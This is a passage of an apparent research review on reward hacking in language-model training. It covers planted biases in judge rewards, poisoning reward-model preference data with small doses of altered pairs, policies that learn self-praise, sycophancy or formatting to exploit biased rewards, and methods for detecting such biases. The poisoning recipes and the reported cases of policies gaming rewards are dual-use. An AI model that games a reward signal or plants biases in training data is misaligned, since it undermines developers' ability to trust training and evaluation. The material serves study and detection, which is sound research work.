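| VerInstruct | Tone | None | – | – |

In the two settings without hacking, the proxy and clean rewards stayed close together throughout. Wang and colleagues think this happened because few answers to a formatting instruction end with a blessing, and they expect that much longer training might change this result.

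*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* supports the point about rarity. In its controlled experiments, reinforcement learning with a sparse reward couldn't teach a behaviour that the starting model almost never produced, but a dense and accurate reward could. CHERRL's bonus is all-or-nothing, so an answer close to the required format gets no more reward than one far from it. If the feature never appears by chance, more training steps won't help. Adding a few examples of the feature to the starting model's training would test the explanation more directly.

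### Features that accompany good answers

The delay before onset ranged from 68 to 478 steps. Wang and colleagues attribute this variation to how each feature relates to task success at the start of training. They measure that relationship over the first 60 steps, before any run has reached onset, using an odds ratio, which is the odds of the feature among successful answers divided by its odds among unsuccessful ones. They count an answer as successful if its clean reward exceeds 0.5.

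An odds ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in successful and unsuccessful answers. If self-praise appears in 10% of unsuccessful answers and the odds ratio is 0.53, it appears in about 5.6% of successful ones. A policy learning to write better answers will therefore tend to produce less self-praise, unless the bonus outweighs this tendency.

Within each dataset, the lower a bias's odds ratio, the later its onset. Across all six runs, the rank correlation between the two is −0.83, but with only six points, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Much of the pattern also comes from one bias, self-praise, which has by far the lowest ratios and the latest onsets in both datasets. The other four ratios all lie between 0.86 and 1.09.

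The proposed mechanism also looks too weak to explain the whole delay. Suppose half of the HealthBench answers without self-praise succeed. At an odds ratio of 0.57, about 36% of those with it succeed. If a success earned 1 and a failure 0, self-praise would lower the clean reward by 0.14 on average, leaving a net gain of 0.36 from the 0.5 bonus. Self-praise should then take roughly 1.4 times as long to spread as a feature that gains the full bonus, but its onset came five times as late as the lexical bias's on the same dataset.

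Rarity could account for much of the rest. In a simple model where a feature's log-odds rise at a constant rate, a feature that starts in one answer in 1,000 takes about 3.5 times as long to reach 20% as one that starts in one answer in 20. With the factor of 1.4 included, it would take about five times as long. These starting frequencies are invented. The odds ratio doesn't measure how common a feature is, so it can't separate the two explanations. A better test would compare features that are equally common at the start but differ in their relation to quality.

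Pooling all 60 steps of the window causes a further problem. Clean rewards tend to rise early in training, so if a planted feature is becoming more common at the same time, pooling makes it look associated with success even if the two are unrelated at any single step. The tone bias on HealthBench reached onset only eight steps after the window closed, so it may already have been spreading during the window. If so, fast adoption would have raised the odds ratio, whereas the paper argues that the high odds ratio led to fast adoption.

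### Slow growth of the format bias

After onset, most features spread quickly. Wang and colleagues report that the feature's prevalence rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps in every hacked run except the one with the format bias on VerInstruct.

Their explanation is that the format is hard for Qwen3-4B to produce. When they instructed the model to include each feature and tested it 300 times, it succeeded in 100% of trials for the lexical bias, 98.67% for tone, 95% for self-praise and 66% for format. A policy that fails a third of the time even when told to use the format will earn the bonus less reliably when it has to discover the format by itself.

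This is plausible, but the slow growth occurred in only one run. The other three success rates are too similar to show whether growth speed generally depends on difficulty. Planting several formats of increasing difficulty would settle the question.

### Changing the size of the bonus

Wang and colleagues repeated two of the settings with $\alpha$ at 0.3 and 1.0. For each, the table gives the onset and the odds ratio over the first 30 and 60 steps.

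| Setting | Measure | α = 0.3 | α = 0.5 | α = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, lexical | Onset | 133 | 91 | 70 |
| | Odds ratio, 30 steps | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| | Odds ratio, 60 steps | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| VerInstruct, format | Onset | 316 | 301 | 262 |
| | Odds ratio, 30 steps | 0.93 | 1.01 | 1.07 |
| | Odds ratio, 60 steps | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

A larger bonus made the onset earlier in both settings, and the lexical bias always appeared well before the format bias. Wang and colleagues conclude that lower odds ratios go with later onsets at every bonus size, but their numbers don't support this. The format bias should then have the lower ratio, yet its ratio is higher in five of the six comparisons. Only the 60-step ratios at $\alpha = 0.5$, which the main analysis uses, fit the claim. The two settings also use different datasets, so comparing them doesn't isolate the relationship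 between odds ratio and onset.

The ratios also vary within each row. All three format runs began from the same model, but their 30-step ratios range from 0.93 to 1.07, a spread comparable to the differences between most of the biases in the main analysis. The contrast between self-praise and the other biases is large enough to hold despite this variation, but the finer ordering is not reliable.

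Raising $\alpha$ from 0.3 to 1.0 more than tripled the bonus but only roughly halved the time to onset of the lexical bias. GRPO's division by the standard deviation probably explains part of this, because a larger bonus also widens the spread of scores in the group. Suppose a group contains eight answers, one of which has the feature, and the clean rewards have a standard deviation of 0.2. If that answer is of average quality, its advantage is about 1.2 at $\alpha = 0.3$, 1.7 at 0.5 and 2.3 at 1.0. However large the bonus gets, the advantage in this example can't exceed about 2.65.

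If the gap thresholds were the same at every bonus size, larger bonuses would show earlier onset partly because of how onset is defined. A gap of 0.08 requires 27% of answers to earn a bonus of 0.3, but only 8% to earn a bonus of 1.0. Prevalence is a safer measure here because its definition doesn't include the bonus size $\alpha$. On HealthBench, the lexical feature reached 20% prevalence at step 139 with the smallest bonus, step 93 with the middle one and step 80 with the largest, so larger bonuses did speed up adoption.

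The size of the bonus hardly affected the format feature, which took 140, 140 and 143 steps to go from 20% to 30% prevalence as the bonus increased. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that difficulty limits the growth. But the curves would also be this similar if the bonus had little to do with the rise, for example if training on VerInstruct's ordinary rubrics already favoured answers in three parts. Counting the format feature in a run with $\alpha$ at zero could distinguish the two explanations, and Wang and colleagues already trained policies without a planted bias for their benchmark comparison.

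### Benchmark scores after training

Wang and colleagues also tested the trained policies on benchmarks outside the training loop. For the policies trained on VerInstruct, the matching test is IFBench, which measures how well a model follows precise instructions. For those trained on HealthBench, it is HealthBench itself.

| Policy | IFBench, after VerInstruct | HealthBench, after HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
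| Before training | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Trained without a planted bias | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Lexical bias | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Format bias | 27.3 | – |
| Tone bias | – | 43.2 |
| Self-praise bias | 23.7 | 36.1 |

Every hacked policy scored lower than the policy trained without a bias. On IFBench, all three hacked policies also scored lower than the model before training. On HealthBench, only the self-praise policy did. The lexical policy gained 1.6 points and the tone policy 0.4, compared with 4.6 for the policy trained without a bias.

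Whether these last two runs count as hacking depends on the baseline. Laidlaw and colleagues define hacking as pushing the true reward below the starting policy's, so neither run qualifies on this benchmark. Someone who had only the before-and-after scores would conclude that training had worked, if less well than hoped. The loss is visible only in comparison with clean training, and developers who don't know about a bias can't make that comparison.

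A feature that is harmless in itself could produce this result by using up part of a limited amount of optimisation. Once most answers in a group contain "feel free", though, the bonus no longer separates them, and training can return to improving quality. Part of the lost gain might therefore only be delayed, and longer training would recover it. Self-praise, by contrast, seems to conflict with quality, since it did the most damage on both matching benchmarks and had the lowest odds ratios. It also had the latest onset in both datasets, so a late onset does not mean that a bias is mild.

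Some of the differences are small for the size of the test. The IFBench scores are all multiples of a third of a point, which suggests about 300 prompts and a standard error of about 2.6 points for each score. Clean training's gain of 1.6 points would then be 5 prompts and could easily be chance. The lexical and format policies answered about 13 fewer prompts correctly than the starting model, which is some evidence of harm. The self-praise policy answered about 24 fewer correctly, which is harder to attribute to chance. Instruction-following tests may also exaggerate the harm, because one extra sentence can break a constraint on an answer's length or ending without making the answer less useful.

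The results on the two general benchmarks are harder to interpret. On Arena-Hard, the self-praise policy trained on VerInstruct scored 10.5, slightly above the starting model's 10.3 and well above clean training's 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the hacked answers misled the benchmark's evaluator, much as length may have influenced the simulated annotators in 2023. On WritingBench, clean training on HealthBench lowered the score from 4.5 to 4.1. The lexical and tone policies scored 4.0, so most of their decline came from training on medical questions rather than from the bias. The self-praise policy fell to 3.3.

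### How reliable the clean judge is

All the training curves depend on a clean reward from a language model judge. To check this reward, two authors rescored answers from 24 training steps with the same rubrics and guidelines. Their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

That is reasonable agreement for individual answers, but an average error doesn't show whether the judge scores consistently too high or too low. Suppose the clean judge overrates every answer that contains self-praise by 0.1. This wouldn't affect the gap $G(t)$, but once nearly every answer contained self-praise, the clean curve would be 0.1 too high, and a real decline could look like a plateau. Separate error figures for answers with and without the feature would show whether this happens.

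The human check also depended on the rubrics being sound. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* evaluates policies with a panel of three judges from different model families and separates two failures. In one, the training judge gives credit for criteria that stronger judges mark as unmet. In the other, the rubric is incomplete, and even strong judges using it prefer answers that judges without a rubric rate worse overall. Rescoring with the same rubric can catch the first failure but not the second. In CHERRL, a policy could therefore get worse in ways the rubric doesn't measure and still score well with both the clean judge and the human raters.

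The policy's size also limits the results. Wang and colleagues mainly used Qwen3-4B because of computing costs, and the experiments still took about 2,000 hours on H100 processors. A larger policy could probably produce the three-part format more reliably, so the one bias that spread slowly here might spread as fast as the others. It might also produce a different mix of features before training, which would change the odds ratios and the starting frequencies. The onset steps in particular describe this model on these two datasets and would need to be measured again for other policies.

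## Teaching a reward model a bias through its training data

CHERRL adds its bonus after the judge has scored an answer, which leaves the judge unchanged. Experimenters can instead plant a bias by altering the comparisons a reward model learns from. The bias then becomes part of the model's own scores, much as it does when real annotators favour long answers.

### Ways to alter the comparisons

Suppose experimenters want a reward model to score answers higher when they open with "Great question!", and in their dataset the phrase is unrelated to quality. Among pairs where only one answer has the phrase, that answer is the preferred one half the time.

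One option is to relabel some of these pairs, which requires no new text. If responses with the phrase won 50% of the comparisons, reversing 60% of their losses raises that share to 80%. But 30% of the labels on these pairs now contradict the raters, so the reward model also learns less about quality. If a policy trained on its scores gets worse, the cause could be the bias or the weaker quality signal.

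Experimenters can plant a bias toward a phrase by adding new preference pairs to the training data. They take an answer that contains the phrase, delete the phrase from a copy, and label the original as the winner. The two answers are otherwise the same, so the reward model learns nothing false about other features. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) planted a bias toward bold text and lists this way in *From Lists to Emojis*.

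The same method also works in reverse, to remove a bias. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), GPT-4o adds the feature to rejected answers, and a judge checks that the chosen answer is still better and that only the rejected one has the feature. This produced 528 to 811 usable pairs for each of three reward models. Experimenters who want to plant a bias could also use this check.

Changing only one feature of a text is hard. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to change only one property of a text and found that it also corrected spelling. The reward score of one film review full of typos rose from −7.6 to −5.6 when GPT-4o rewrote it so that it no longer began with a vowel. The score stayed at −5.6 when GPT-4o restored the opening vowel, so the first letter had not caused the gain. A training pair made from the original and the first rewrite would have taught a reward model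 about typos. Reber and colleagues therefore compare the two rewrites, since both have corrected spelling. Experimenters could build training pairs in the same way.

Resampling changes which examples enter the dataset without altering any text or label. Reber and colleagues sorted film reviews into four groups, by length and by whether the review was positive, and drew samples of about 9,150 reviews. The first sample had 2,287 from each group, so half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones were long. They then raised the share of long reviews among the positive ones to 100% in steps of 5 percentage points, and lowered it among the negative ones by the same amount. At 75%, the sample had 3,430 long positive reviews, 1,143 short positive, 1,143 long negative and 3,430 short negative. In every sample, half of the reviews were long and half were positive.

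Reber and colleagues used these samples to test a method for measuring a feature's effect on a score, and did not train a reward model on them. They scored the reviews with a sentiment classifier, which should respond very little to length. When they compared the average scores of long and short reviews, length seemed to matter more as the correlation grew, but their estimate from double rewrites stayed near zero. Anyone who measures a taught bias by comparing averages could make the same mistake.

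One could try to plant a bias with such a sample by pairing positive reviews with negative ones, labeling the positive review as the winner, and training a reward model on the pairs. This might fail because every label would be correct, so a model that classifies sentiment perfectly could predict them all without using length.

### Scripted annotators and simulated robots

Earlier research on robots planted errors by scripting the annotators. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark from simulated walking and manipulation tasks in which a program computes the true reward exactly. A scripted teacher compares two clips of a robot's behaviour and, by default, prefers the one with the higher true reward. Lee and colleagues then gave the teacher one fault at a time:

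- It chooses at random, with better clips more likely to win.
- It reverses 10% of its answers.
- It skips pairs in which both clips are poor.
- It calls two clips equal when their rewards are close.
- It is short-sighted, so each step in a clip counts only 0.9 times as much as the step after it.

Learning algorithms often did badly when the teacher gave wrong answers at random. Skipping pairs or declaring ties did much less harm, and even helped on one of the harder tasks. Of these faults, only short-sightedness is a planted bias, because it consistently favours clips that end well. A short-sighted teacher gives a step ten places before the end only about 35% as much weight as the last step.

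Tien, He and colleagues (2022) used similar scripted annotators in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, but their most striking results came from errors nobody had scripted. They trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons that followed the true reward, then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
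|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, the robots in the training data nearly always approached the patient's mouth from the front. A reward for moving the spoon backwards towards the head therefore fitted the comparisons about as well as a reward for bringing it close to the mouth. The reward model learned something like the first, and the policy moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. This policy scored 277 under the learned reward, while the policy trained on the true reward scored only 124, so the failure came from the learned reward rather than from poor optimisation.

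Tien and colleagues also found that scripted errors could ruin a policy while the reward model's accuracy stayed high. For two of the four kinds of error, accuracy was at least as high as with a perfect annotator. High accuracy on held-out comparisons is therefore poor evidence that a reward model has not learned a bias, whether or not experimenters planted it.

### How a correlation becomes a score

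In the feeding task, comparisons between spoons in front of the face could do little to correct the score of a spoon behind the head. The same thing is easy to show for a text feature in a simple reward model, whose score is the sum of a quality part and a weight $w$ for the feature:

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + w\,b(x,y)$$

Bradley-Terry training uses only the difference between the two answers' scores. If both answers have the feature, or neither does, the feature's weight $w$ cancels out, so only pairs that differ in the feature affect $w$.

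Let $p$ be the share of these pairs in which the answer with the feature wins, and suppose that nothing else about the answers predicts the winner. The average loss is then

$$L(w) = -p \ln \sigma(w) - (1-p) \ln \sigma(-w)$$

Its slope is $\sigma(w) - p$, which is zero when $\sigma(w) = p$. Solving for the weight gives

$$w = \ln \frac{p}{1-p}$$

In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) put "Yes, you are right." before the chosen answer 80% of the time and before the rejected one 20% of the time. An 80/20 split gives a weight of ln 4, or 1.39 points. More comparisons with the same split make the estimated weight more precise but don't change the value it approaches.

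Resampling can give length a larger weight than the sampling percentages suggest. In the sample where 75% of positive reviews and 25% of negative ones are long, randomly pairing positive reviews with negative ones makes the long review the preferred one in 90% of the pairs that differ in length. A reward model that can't detect sentiment at all would then learn a weight of 2.20 on length.

A small skew in the comparisons can also become a large one in the policy. The weight $w$ plays the part of the bias strength $\alpha$, so KL-penalised training multiplies the feature's odds by

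$$e^{w/\beta} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If the phrase wins 60% of comparisons and $\beta$ is 0.1, its odds grow by a factor of 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. A phrase that starts out in 2% of answers ends up in 54%. Lamparth and colleagues cite published evidence that training similarly amplifies a slight length skew in the preference data into a much larger one.

The formula assumes that nothing else predicts the winner. Real data can violate this assumption, making the estimated weight too high or too low. If the feature usually accompanies better answers, quality can explain most of the labels, and the formula overstates the weight. In an experiment in *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026), pairs where only the winning answer had the feature were over 300 times as common as pairs where only the losing answer had it. That ratio would imply a weight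 of 5.8, but the reward model gave the feature only about 0.6 points when the rest of the answer stayed similar.

The formula understates the weight if quality varies independently of the feature. Suppose raters give the feature 1 point, and the answer with the feature is equally likely to be 2 points better or 2 points worse in quality. That answer then wins 61% of comparisons, which the formula converts to a weight of 0.45, although a reward model that scores quality correctly would learn a weight of 1. Experimenters who choose $p$ therefore still have to measure the resulting bias.

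### Why a few pairs can be enough

When experimenters add pairs in which the response with the feature always wins, $p$ is 1 and the formula has no finite value. The loss keeps falling as the weight grows, so the weight rises until training stops.

It rises more and more slowly, however. Suppose each planted pair moves the weight by the learning rate times the slope of its loss, and let $T$ be the learning rate multiplied by the number of planted pairs processed. If the weight starts at zero and the steps are small, it satisfies

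$$w + e^w = 1 + T$$

The weight is 0.44, 2.18 and 4.57 for $T$ equal to 1, 10 and 100. At first it is nearly proportional to the number of pairs, but later each tenfold increase adds only about 2.3. The number of planted pairs therefore matters a lot in a short run, even though any number would eventually push the weight arbitrarily high.

This suggests why very little data can be enough to teach the bias. If no ordinary pair differs in the feature, the planted pairs are the only data about it, even if they make up less than 1% of the dataset, and no other pairs push its weight back down.

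Planted pairs have less effect if the feature is already common. Suppose that in 10% of the ordinary pairs only one answer contains a list, and that answer wins half the time. If planted pairs equal to 0.7% of the original data are added, the answer with the list wins only 53% of all such pairs, and the weight on lists can't settle above 0.13.

A neural network has no separate weight for each feature, so this is only a rough guide. But a language model can probably distinguish lists from prose before reward training, so training only has to connect that distinction to the score.

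### Bold text and lists at different doses

Zhang and colleagues varied the number of planted pairs. They started with UltraFeedback, a dataset in which several language models answer each prompt and GPT-4 scores the answers. They kept pairs of answers whose scores differed by more than 1 point and, for the baseline, deleted every pair that contained the pattern they wanted to plant.

To make the planted pairs, they collected several open models' answers to prompts written by real users, chose answers that contained bold text or a list, and made a copy of each with that formatting removed. They always labeled the original as the preferred answer. They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct as a reward model on the baseline plus the planted pairs, in a single pass with batches of 128 pairs.

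They tested each reward model on 200 counterfactual pairs per pattern. The table shows how often the version with the pattern scored higher, with ties counted as half. A figure of 50% would mean no preference.

| Planted pairs added | Planted pairs per batch | Prefers bold | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 0.2 | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 0.4 | 66.0% | 74.0% |
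| 0.70% | 0.9 | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | 1.8 | – | 79.5% |
| 0.70% bold and 1.40% lists | 2.7 | 83.0% | 80.0% |

The first four rows show separate models for bold and lists. The last row shows one model trained on both kinds of planted pair. Zhang and colleagues used more list pairs than bold pairs for that model because bold text tended to dominate when they added equal amounts.

One planted pair in about 700 raised the preference for lists by 20 points, and ten times as many pairs added only 8 more. This fits the simple model, in which the preference grows more slowly as pairs are added. Bold text fits much less well, since the preference for it rose slowly until planted pairs made up 0.35% of the data and then jumped by 22 points. Each figure has a standard error of about 2 to 3.5 points from the test pairs alone, and a different random seed in training could change it further, so the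 exact shape of either curve is uncertain.

These percentages also don't measure bias strength. In the simple model, even a tiny positive weight would make the version with the feature score higher in every counterfactual pair. In a real reward model, the effect of a list varies from answer to answer, so 77.5% could reflect a large average bonus that varies widely or a small one that varies less. To predict what a policy will do, experimenters need the average score difference, how much it varies, and the KL coefficient.

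The small doses also worked on data without competing examples. When Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on UltraFeedback pairs without deleting any, it preferred bold text in 89% of test pairs and lists in 92.5%. A dose of 0.7% roughly reproduced that preference for bold text, but even 1.4% produced a weaker preference for lists than the undeleted data did.

### A preference without any examples

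The baseline reward model preferred bold text in 57.5% of test pairs, although none of its training pairs contained any. Zhang and colleagues conclude that deleting examples with bold text doesn't completely remove the bias. That's possible in principle, because data without bold text can't determine how a model scores it. The score may depend on what the model learned before reward training, or on how it scores similar formatting, such as headings or capital letters.

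The evidence for it is weak, though. With 200 pairs, an unbiased reward model would be at least this far from 50% about 4% of the time. In a later experiment in the same paper, Zhang and colleagues again deleted every pair with bold text or lists, and this time the reward model preferred bold text only 49% of the time.

In that experiment, the deletion removed 57% of the pairs and made the reward model less accurate on a standard benchmark. A baseline trained on filtered data can therefore differ from the ordinary reward model in more than the one bias, so experimenters should be careful about treating its scores as the true reward.

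### From the reward model to the policy

Zhang and colleagues next used four of their reward models to train policies: the baseline, one trained with planted bold pairs, one with planted list pairs, and one with both. In the first experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote five answers to each of about 59,000 prompts. Each reward model picked the best and worst answers to each prompt, and DPO trained a policy on those pairs of answers. This is *offline* training, because all the answers come from the starting model.

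The starting model already used bold text and lists often. All four policies used both even more often, and the policy trained with the bold-biased reward model increased its use of bold text the most.

Even the baseline reward model increased the use of lists, although it had shown almost no preference for them on counterfactual pairs. Zhang and colleagues see this as further evidence that deleting examples isn't enough. But the analysis by Shapira and colleagues suggests another explanation. The effect on the policy depends on whether answers with lists score higher among the starting model's own answers, for whatever reason. If the starting model's more detailed answers tend to use lists and the reward model gives higher scores for detail, training will produce more lists even if the lists themselves don't affect the score.

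The second experiment compared offline DPO with two online methods, iterative DPO and PPO, in which the policy keeps writing new answers as it trains. The starting model was a version of Llama-3-8B that used the patterns much less. Offline DPO used all 60,000 training prompts at once, while iterative DPO used 20,000 in each of three rounds, with new answers from the current policy each time. After one round, the iterative DPO policy was about as biased as the offline policy was after training on all 60,000 prompts, and the later rounds made it much more biased. PPO also produced a stronger bias than offline DPO.

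Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to exploration, since an online policy can discover answers that exploit the bias more fully and then learn from them. This is reasonable and agrees with the finding that more prompts for the same starting model added little. But the methods also differed in how far they let the policy move. The researchers replaced the reference model with the current policy after each round of iterative DPO. In the ideal case, each round then multiplies the feature's odds by $e^{\alpha/\beta}$ again, so three rounds have the same effect as one round with a third of the KL penalty.

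The PPO runs started with a KL coefficient of 0.01, compared with 0.1 for DPO. The two settings aren't directly comparable, because DPO here used only the ranking of the best and worst answers, not the size of the score difference. Still, PPO's weaker penalty may explain part of the result. Running iterative DPO with a fixed reference model would show how much of the extra bias comes from exploration.

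These experiments show that policies can amplify a bias that came from 1% to 2% of the reward model's training data. They measured only how often the patterns appeared, not how much true reward the policies lost.

### Comparison with an explicit bonus

When a bias is taught through data, the reward model has to turn annotators' preferences, or accidents of the dataset, into a score before a policy can exploit them. An explicit bonus skips this step, so experimenters who want to study it, or to study methods that inspect training data, have to plant the bias in the data.

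Teaching a reward model a bias through its training data gives up the fixed bonus that Wang and colleagues use in CHERRL. A taught bonus varies from answer to answer, and this variation can strengthen the effect on the policy because training gives exponentially more weight to high scores. Suppose the bonus for "Great question!" averages 0.5 points and is normally distributed across answers to the same prompt, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If this variation is unrelated to quality and $\beta$ is 0.1, the phrase's odds grow by a factor of about 1,100, instead of 148 with a constant bonus. Its frequency rises from 2% to 96%, instead of to 75%.

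The bias may also spread to related features, so training pairs that favor bold text could raise the scores of headings or long answers. For models with a single planted pattern, Zhang and colleagues reported only the preference for that pattern, so their dose experiments can't show whether the bias spread.

They did find a similar side effect in FsfairX, an existing reward model. Other researchers had trained it further on data meant to reduce several biases, but not its preference for lists, which rose from 68.5% to 84%. Experimenters who teach a bias should also test related features and compare the results with those of a reward model trained without the planted pairs.

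That second reward model can also stand in for the clean reward, but it will disagree with the first for some reasons unrelated to the planted bias. Training several baselines with different random seeds would show how large these ordinary disagreements are. Only a larger disagreement would be good evidence of the planted error.

Experimenters can sometimes avoid this problem by choosing a task with an exact true reward, as the robot studies did. They could collect worked answers to arithmetic problems, use comparisons between them to teach a reward model to favour a phrase, and check the final numbers with a program. They would still need to measure the size and spread of the bias, but they could measure the loss of correct answers exactly.

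## Using planted biases to test methods that find biases

*RewardExplainer* searched 50 pairs of answers scored by an existing reward model and found six candidate biases, including redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and quantified uncertainty. Retraining the model against them improved its results on two bias benchmarks, which is some evidence that the candidates are real. But without a complete list of the model's biases, nobody knows how many the search missed.

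Researchers who plant a bias can tell when a method misses it. If they plant many, the share that the method finds is its *recall*. They also need to count *false alarms*, which are reports of biases that don't exist.

Detecting a bias can mean finding the labels that introduced it, finding it in the trained reward model, or finding when a policy began to exploit it. Each needs its own test, because a method can flag suspicious labels without identifying the bias behind them, or show that a reward model scores responses with lists higher without showing whether a policy has started writing more lists.

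### Finding altered labels

In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) planted two biases in Anthropic's helpfulness data, where people had picked the more helpful of two replies. To plant a length bias, they selected 20% of 15,000 training pairs and labeled the longer reply as preferred in each. Most of these pairs already had that label, so only about 980 labels changed, or 6.56% of the full set. To plant a sycophancy bias, they had two language models rate each reply's sycophancy from 1 to 5, then reversed the label wherever the preferred reply scored lower by less than 1.5 points. This changed about 630 labels, or 4.17%.

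They then trained a reward model on the altered data and calculated an *influence score* for each training pair $d$. The score estimates how fast the loss on a separate validation set would change if training gave that pair slightly more weight:

$$I(d) = -\nabla L_{\text{val}}^{\top} \, H^{-1} \, \nabla \ell(d)$$

Here $\nabla \ell(d)$ is the gradient of the pair's loss. The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the training loss, and multiplying the pair's gradient by the inverse of $H$ gives the shift in the trained parameters that extra weight on the pair would cause. The gradient $\nabla L_{\text{val}}$ converts this shift into a change in validation loss. A positive score means more weight on the pair would make the reward model worse on the validation set. Since $H$ is too large to invert exactly, Min and colleagues approximated its inverse and compressed each gradient from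 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes.

Whether a training pair makes the reward model worse is measured by the loss on a validation set. For length, this set contained 2,629 pairs in which people had preferred the shorter reply, so a training pair that teaches the reward model to favor long replies raises the loss and gets a high score. For sycophancy, the set contained 171 pairs in which the less sycophantic reply was preferred.

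The table compares influence scores with four simpler ways to rank labels by how suspicious they are. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen flipped label ranks above a randomly chosen unflipped one, so 0.5 is chance. The "wrongly flagged" columns show the share of unflipped labels that each method flags when its threshold is set to catch 80% of the flipped ones.

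| Method | Length: AUC | Length: wrongly flagged | Sycophancy: AUC | Sycophancy: wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence score | 0.800 | 34% | 0.711 | 51% |
| Reward model's confidence in the label | 0.616 | 64% | 0.585 | 70% |
| Reward model's uncertainty | 0.589 | 67% | 0.533 | 72% |
| Distance from the average validation pair | 0.576 | 72% | 0.560 | 76% |
| Distance from the nearest validation pairs | 0.582 | 70% | 0.533 | 77% |

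Influence scores did best by a wide margin, but flipped labels are rare, so most of the labels the method flags are unflipped. At the 80% threshold, it catches about 790 of the flipped length labels and also flags about 4,700 unflipped ones. Only one flagged label in seven is therefore a flipped one for length, and one in 16 for sycophancy.

The baselines are also weak. None of them uses reply length directly, although every flipped length label favours the longer reply. A rule that flagged every pair in which the longer reply won would catch all the flipped labels. It would also flag between 61% and 72% of the others, depending on how often the shorter reply wins in the original data, which gives an AUC of 0.64 to 0.70. Influence scores still beat this rule, but by less than they beat the four baselines in the table, all of which do worse than the rule. Min and colleagues also asked GPT-4o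 which reply was more helpful. On length, it caught only 5.3 percentage points fewer of the flipped labels than influence scores did at the same false-alarm rate, compared with 14.8 points fewer on sycophancy.

Using influence scores also requires knowing which bias to look for. When Min and colleagues replaced the validation set with pairs in which the longer reply had won, the AUC for length fell to 0.202, close to one minus the original value. Someone who suspected the wrong bias would have picked out mainly unaltered labels. The method needs little validation data (50 pairs were enough for length), but the pairs should resemble the training data. The AUC was 0.620 with pairs from a different dataset.

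Some of the labels counted as false alarms may actually be wrong, because human labels contain errors. Min and colleagues ran the length method on the original data and had four annotators, two of them authors, judge the 100 most suspicious pairs and 100 random ones without seeing the labels. The annotators disagreed with the label in 47 of the suspicious pairs and 13 of the random ones. For sycophancy, the figures were 55 and 33. If 13% of the original labels are wrong, the unflipped labels in the length experiment included about 1,800 errors, nearly twice the number planted. The table therefore probably overstates the number of false alarms, though nobody checked the labels that the method flagged in that experiment.

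A high influence score doesn't prove that a label is wrong. Min and colleagues reversed the labels with the highest scores, 9.84% of the dataset, and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy rose from 50% to 64% on validation pairs where the shorter reply had won, but fell from 45% to 38% where the longer one had. Accuracy across all validation pairs rose only from 47% to 49%. The reward model trained on the original labels also scored 49%, no better than guessing. The method might behave differently with a reward model that predicts people's choices well.

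### Searching for an unknown preference

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, search for biases without suspecting a particular one. They count a feature as a bias if adding it to answers raises the average reward while a judge, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, usually prefers the answers without it. The search needs only the reward model's scores, and it has three steps:

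1. **Propose.** Six open language models answer prompts on one topic, and the reward model scores the answers. Another language model sees several answers to the same prompt with their scores and suggests features that might explain the differences. Merging similar suggestions leaves 64 candidates.
2. **Test.** A language model adds each feature to existing answers and changes as little else as possible. These counterfactual pairs show how the feature affects the reward and the judge's preference.
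3. **Refine.** The search keeps the 16 candidates that best combine a high reward with a low opinion from the judge. A language model writes four variations of each, and the search tests them in the same way. There are five rounds of testing in all.

The researchers don't tell the model making the suggestions that they are looking for reward-model biases, because it might then list well-known ones. They also reverse the scores they show it, so that high-reward answers look bad and it searches them for faults.

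Refinement can reach features that the first step overlooked. One series of variations led from spelling mistakes, which the reward model penalised, to extra spaces between words, which it rewarded. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy also compared five rounds with three rounds and with a single large batch, testing 320 candidates in each version. Five rounds worked best, but the researchers ran each version only once.

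To measure recall, the researchers planted three biases in an ordinary reward model's scores, favoring openings such as "Sure" or "Certainly", section headings, and lists. Simple text patterns can detect all three features, so the researchers knew which answers had them. For answers with the planted feature, they added a fixed bonus to the reward and subtracted the same amount from the score that stood in for the judge's opinion. They also added random noise to both scores to imitate the effect of other features. They then checked whether the first step suggested the planted feature.

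The model often suggested the planted feature, even when the noise was much larger than the bonus. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy infer that the model also suggests features that don't separate high scores from low ones. If so, this weakens the evidence for recall. A language model that reads a batch of chatty answers might mention their "Sure" openings whatever the scores are. Running the same test with the bonus set to zero would show how often this happens. If the feature came up just as often, the experiment would have measured how noticeable it is rather than whether the method can detect a preference. Indiscriminate suggestions aren't necessarily a flaw in the search, since the next step tests them, but the recall experiment left that step out.

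How often the feature appeared in the sampled answers mattered much more. The first step worked best when a fair share of the answers had the feature and a fair share lacked it. This makes sense because a group of answers can reveal a preference only if it contains both kinds. If the model is given eight answers at a time and half of all answers have the feature, 99% of groups contain both kinds. If only 2% of answers have it, 15% of groups do. The success rates are uncertain because each comes from ten trials. Eight successes out of ten, for example, would be consistent with a true rate from 49% to 94%.

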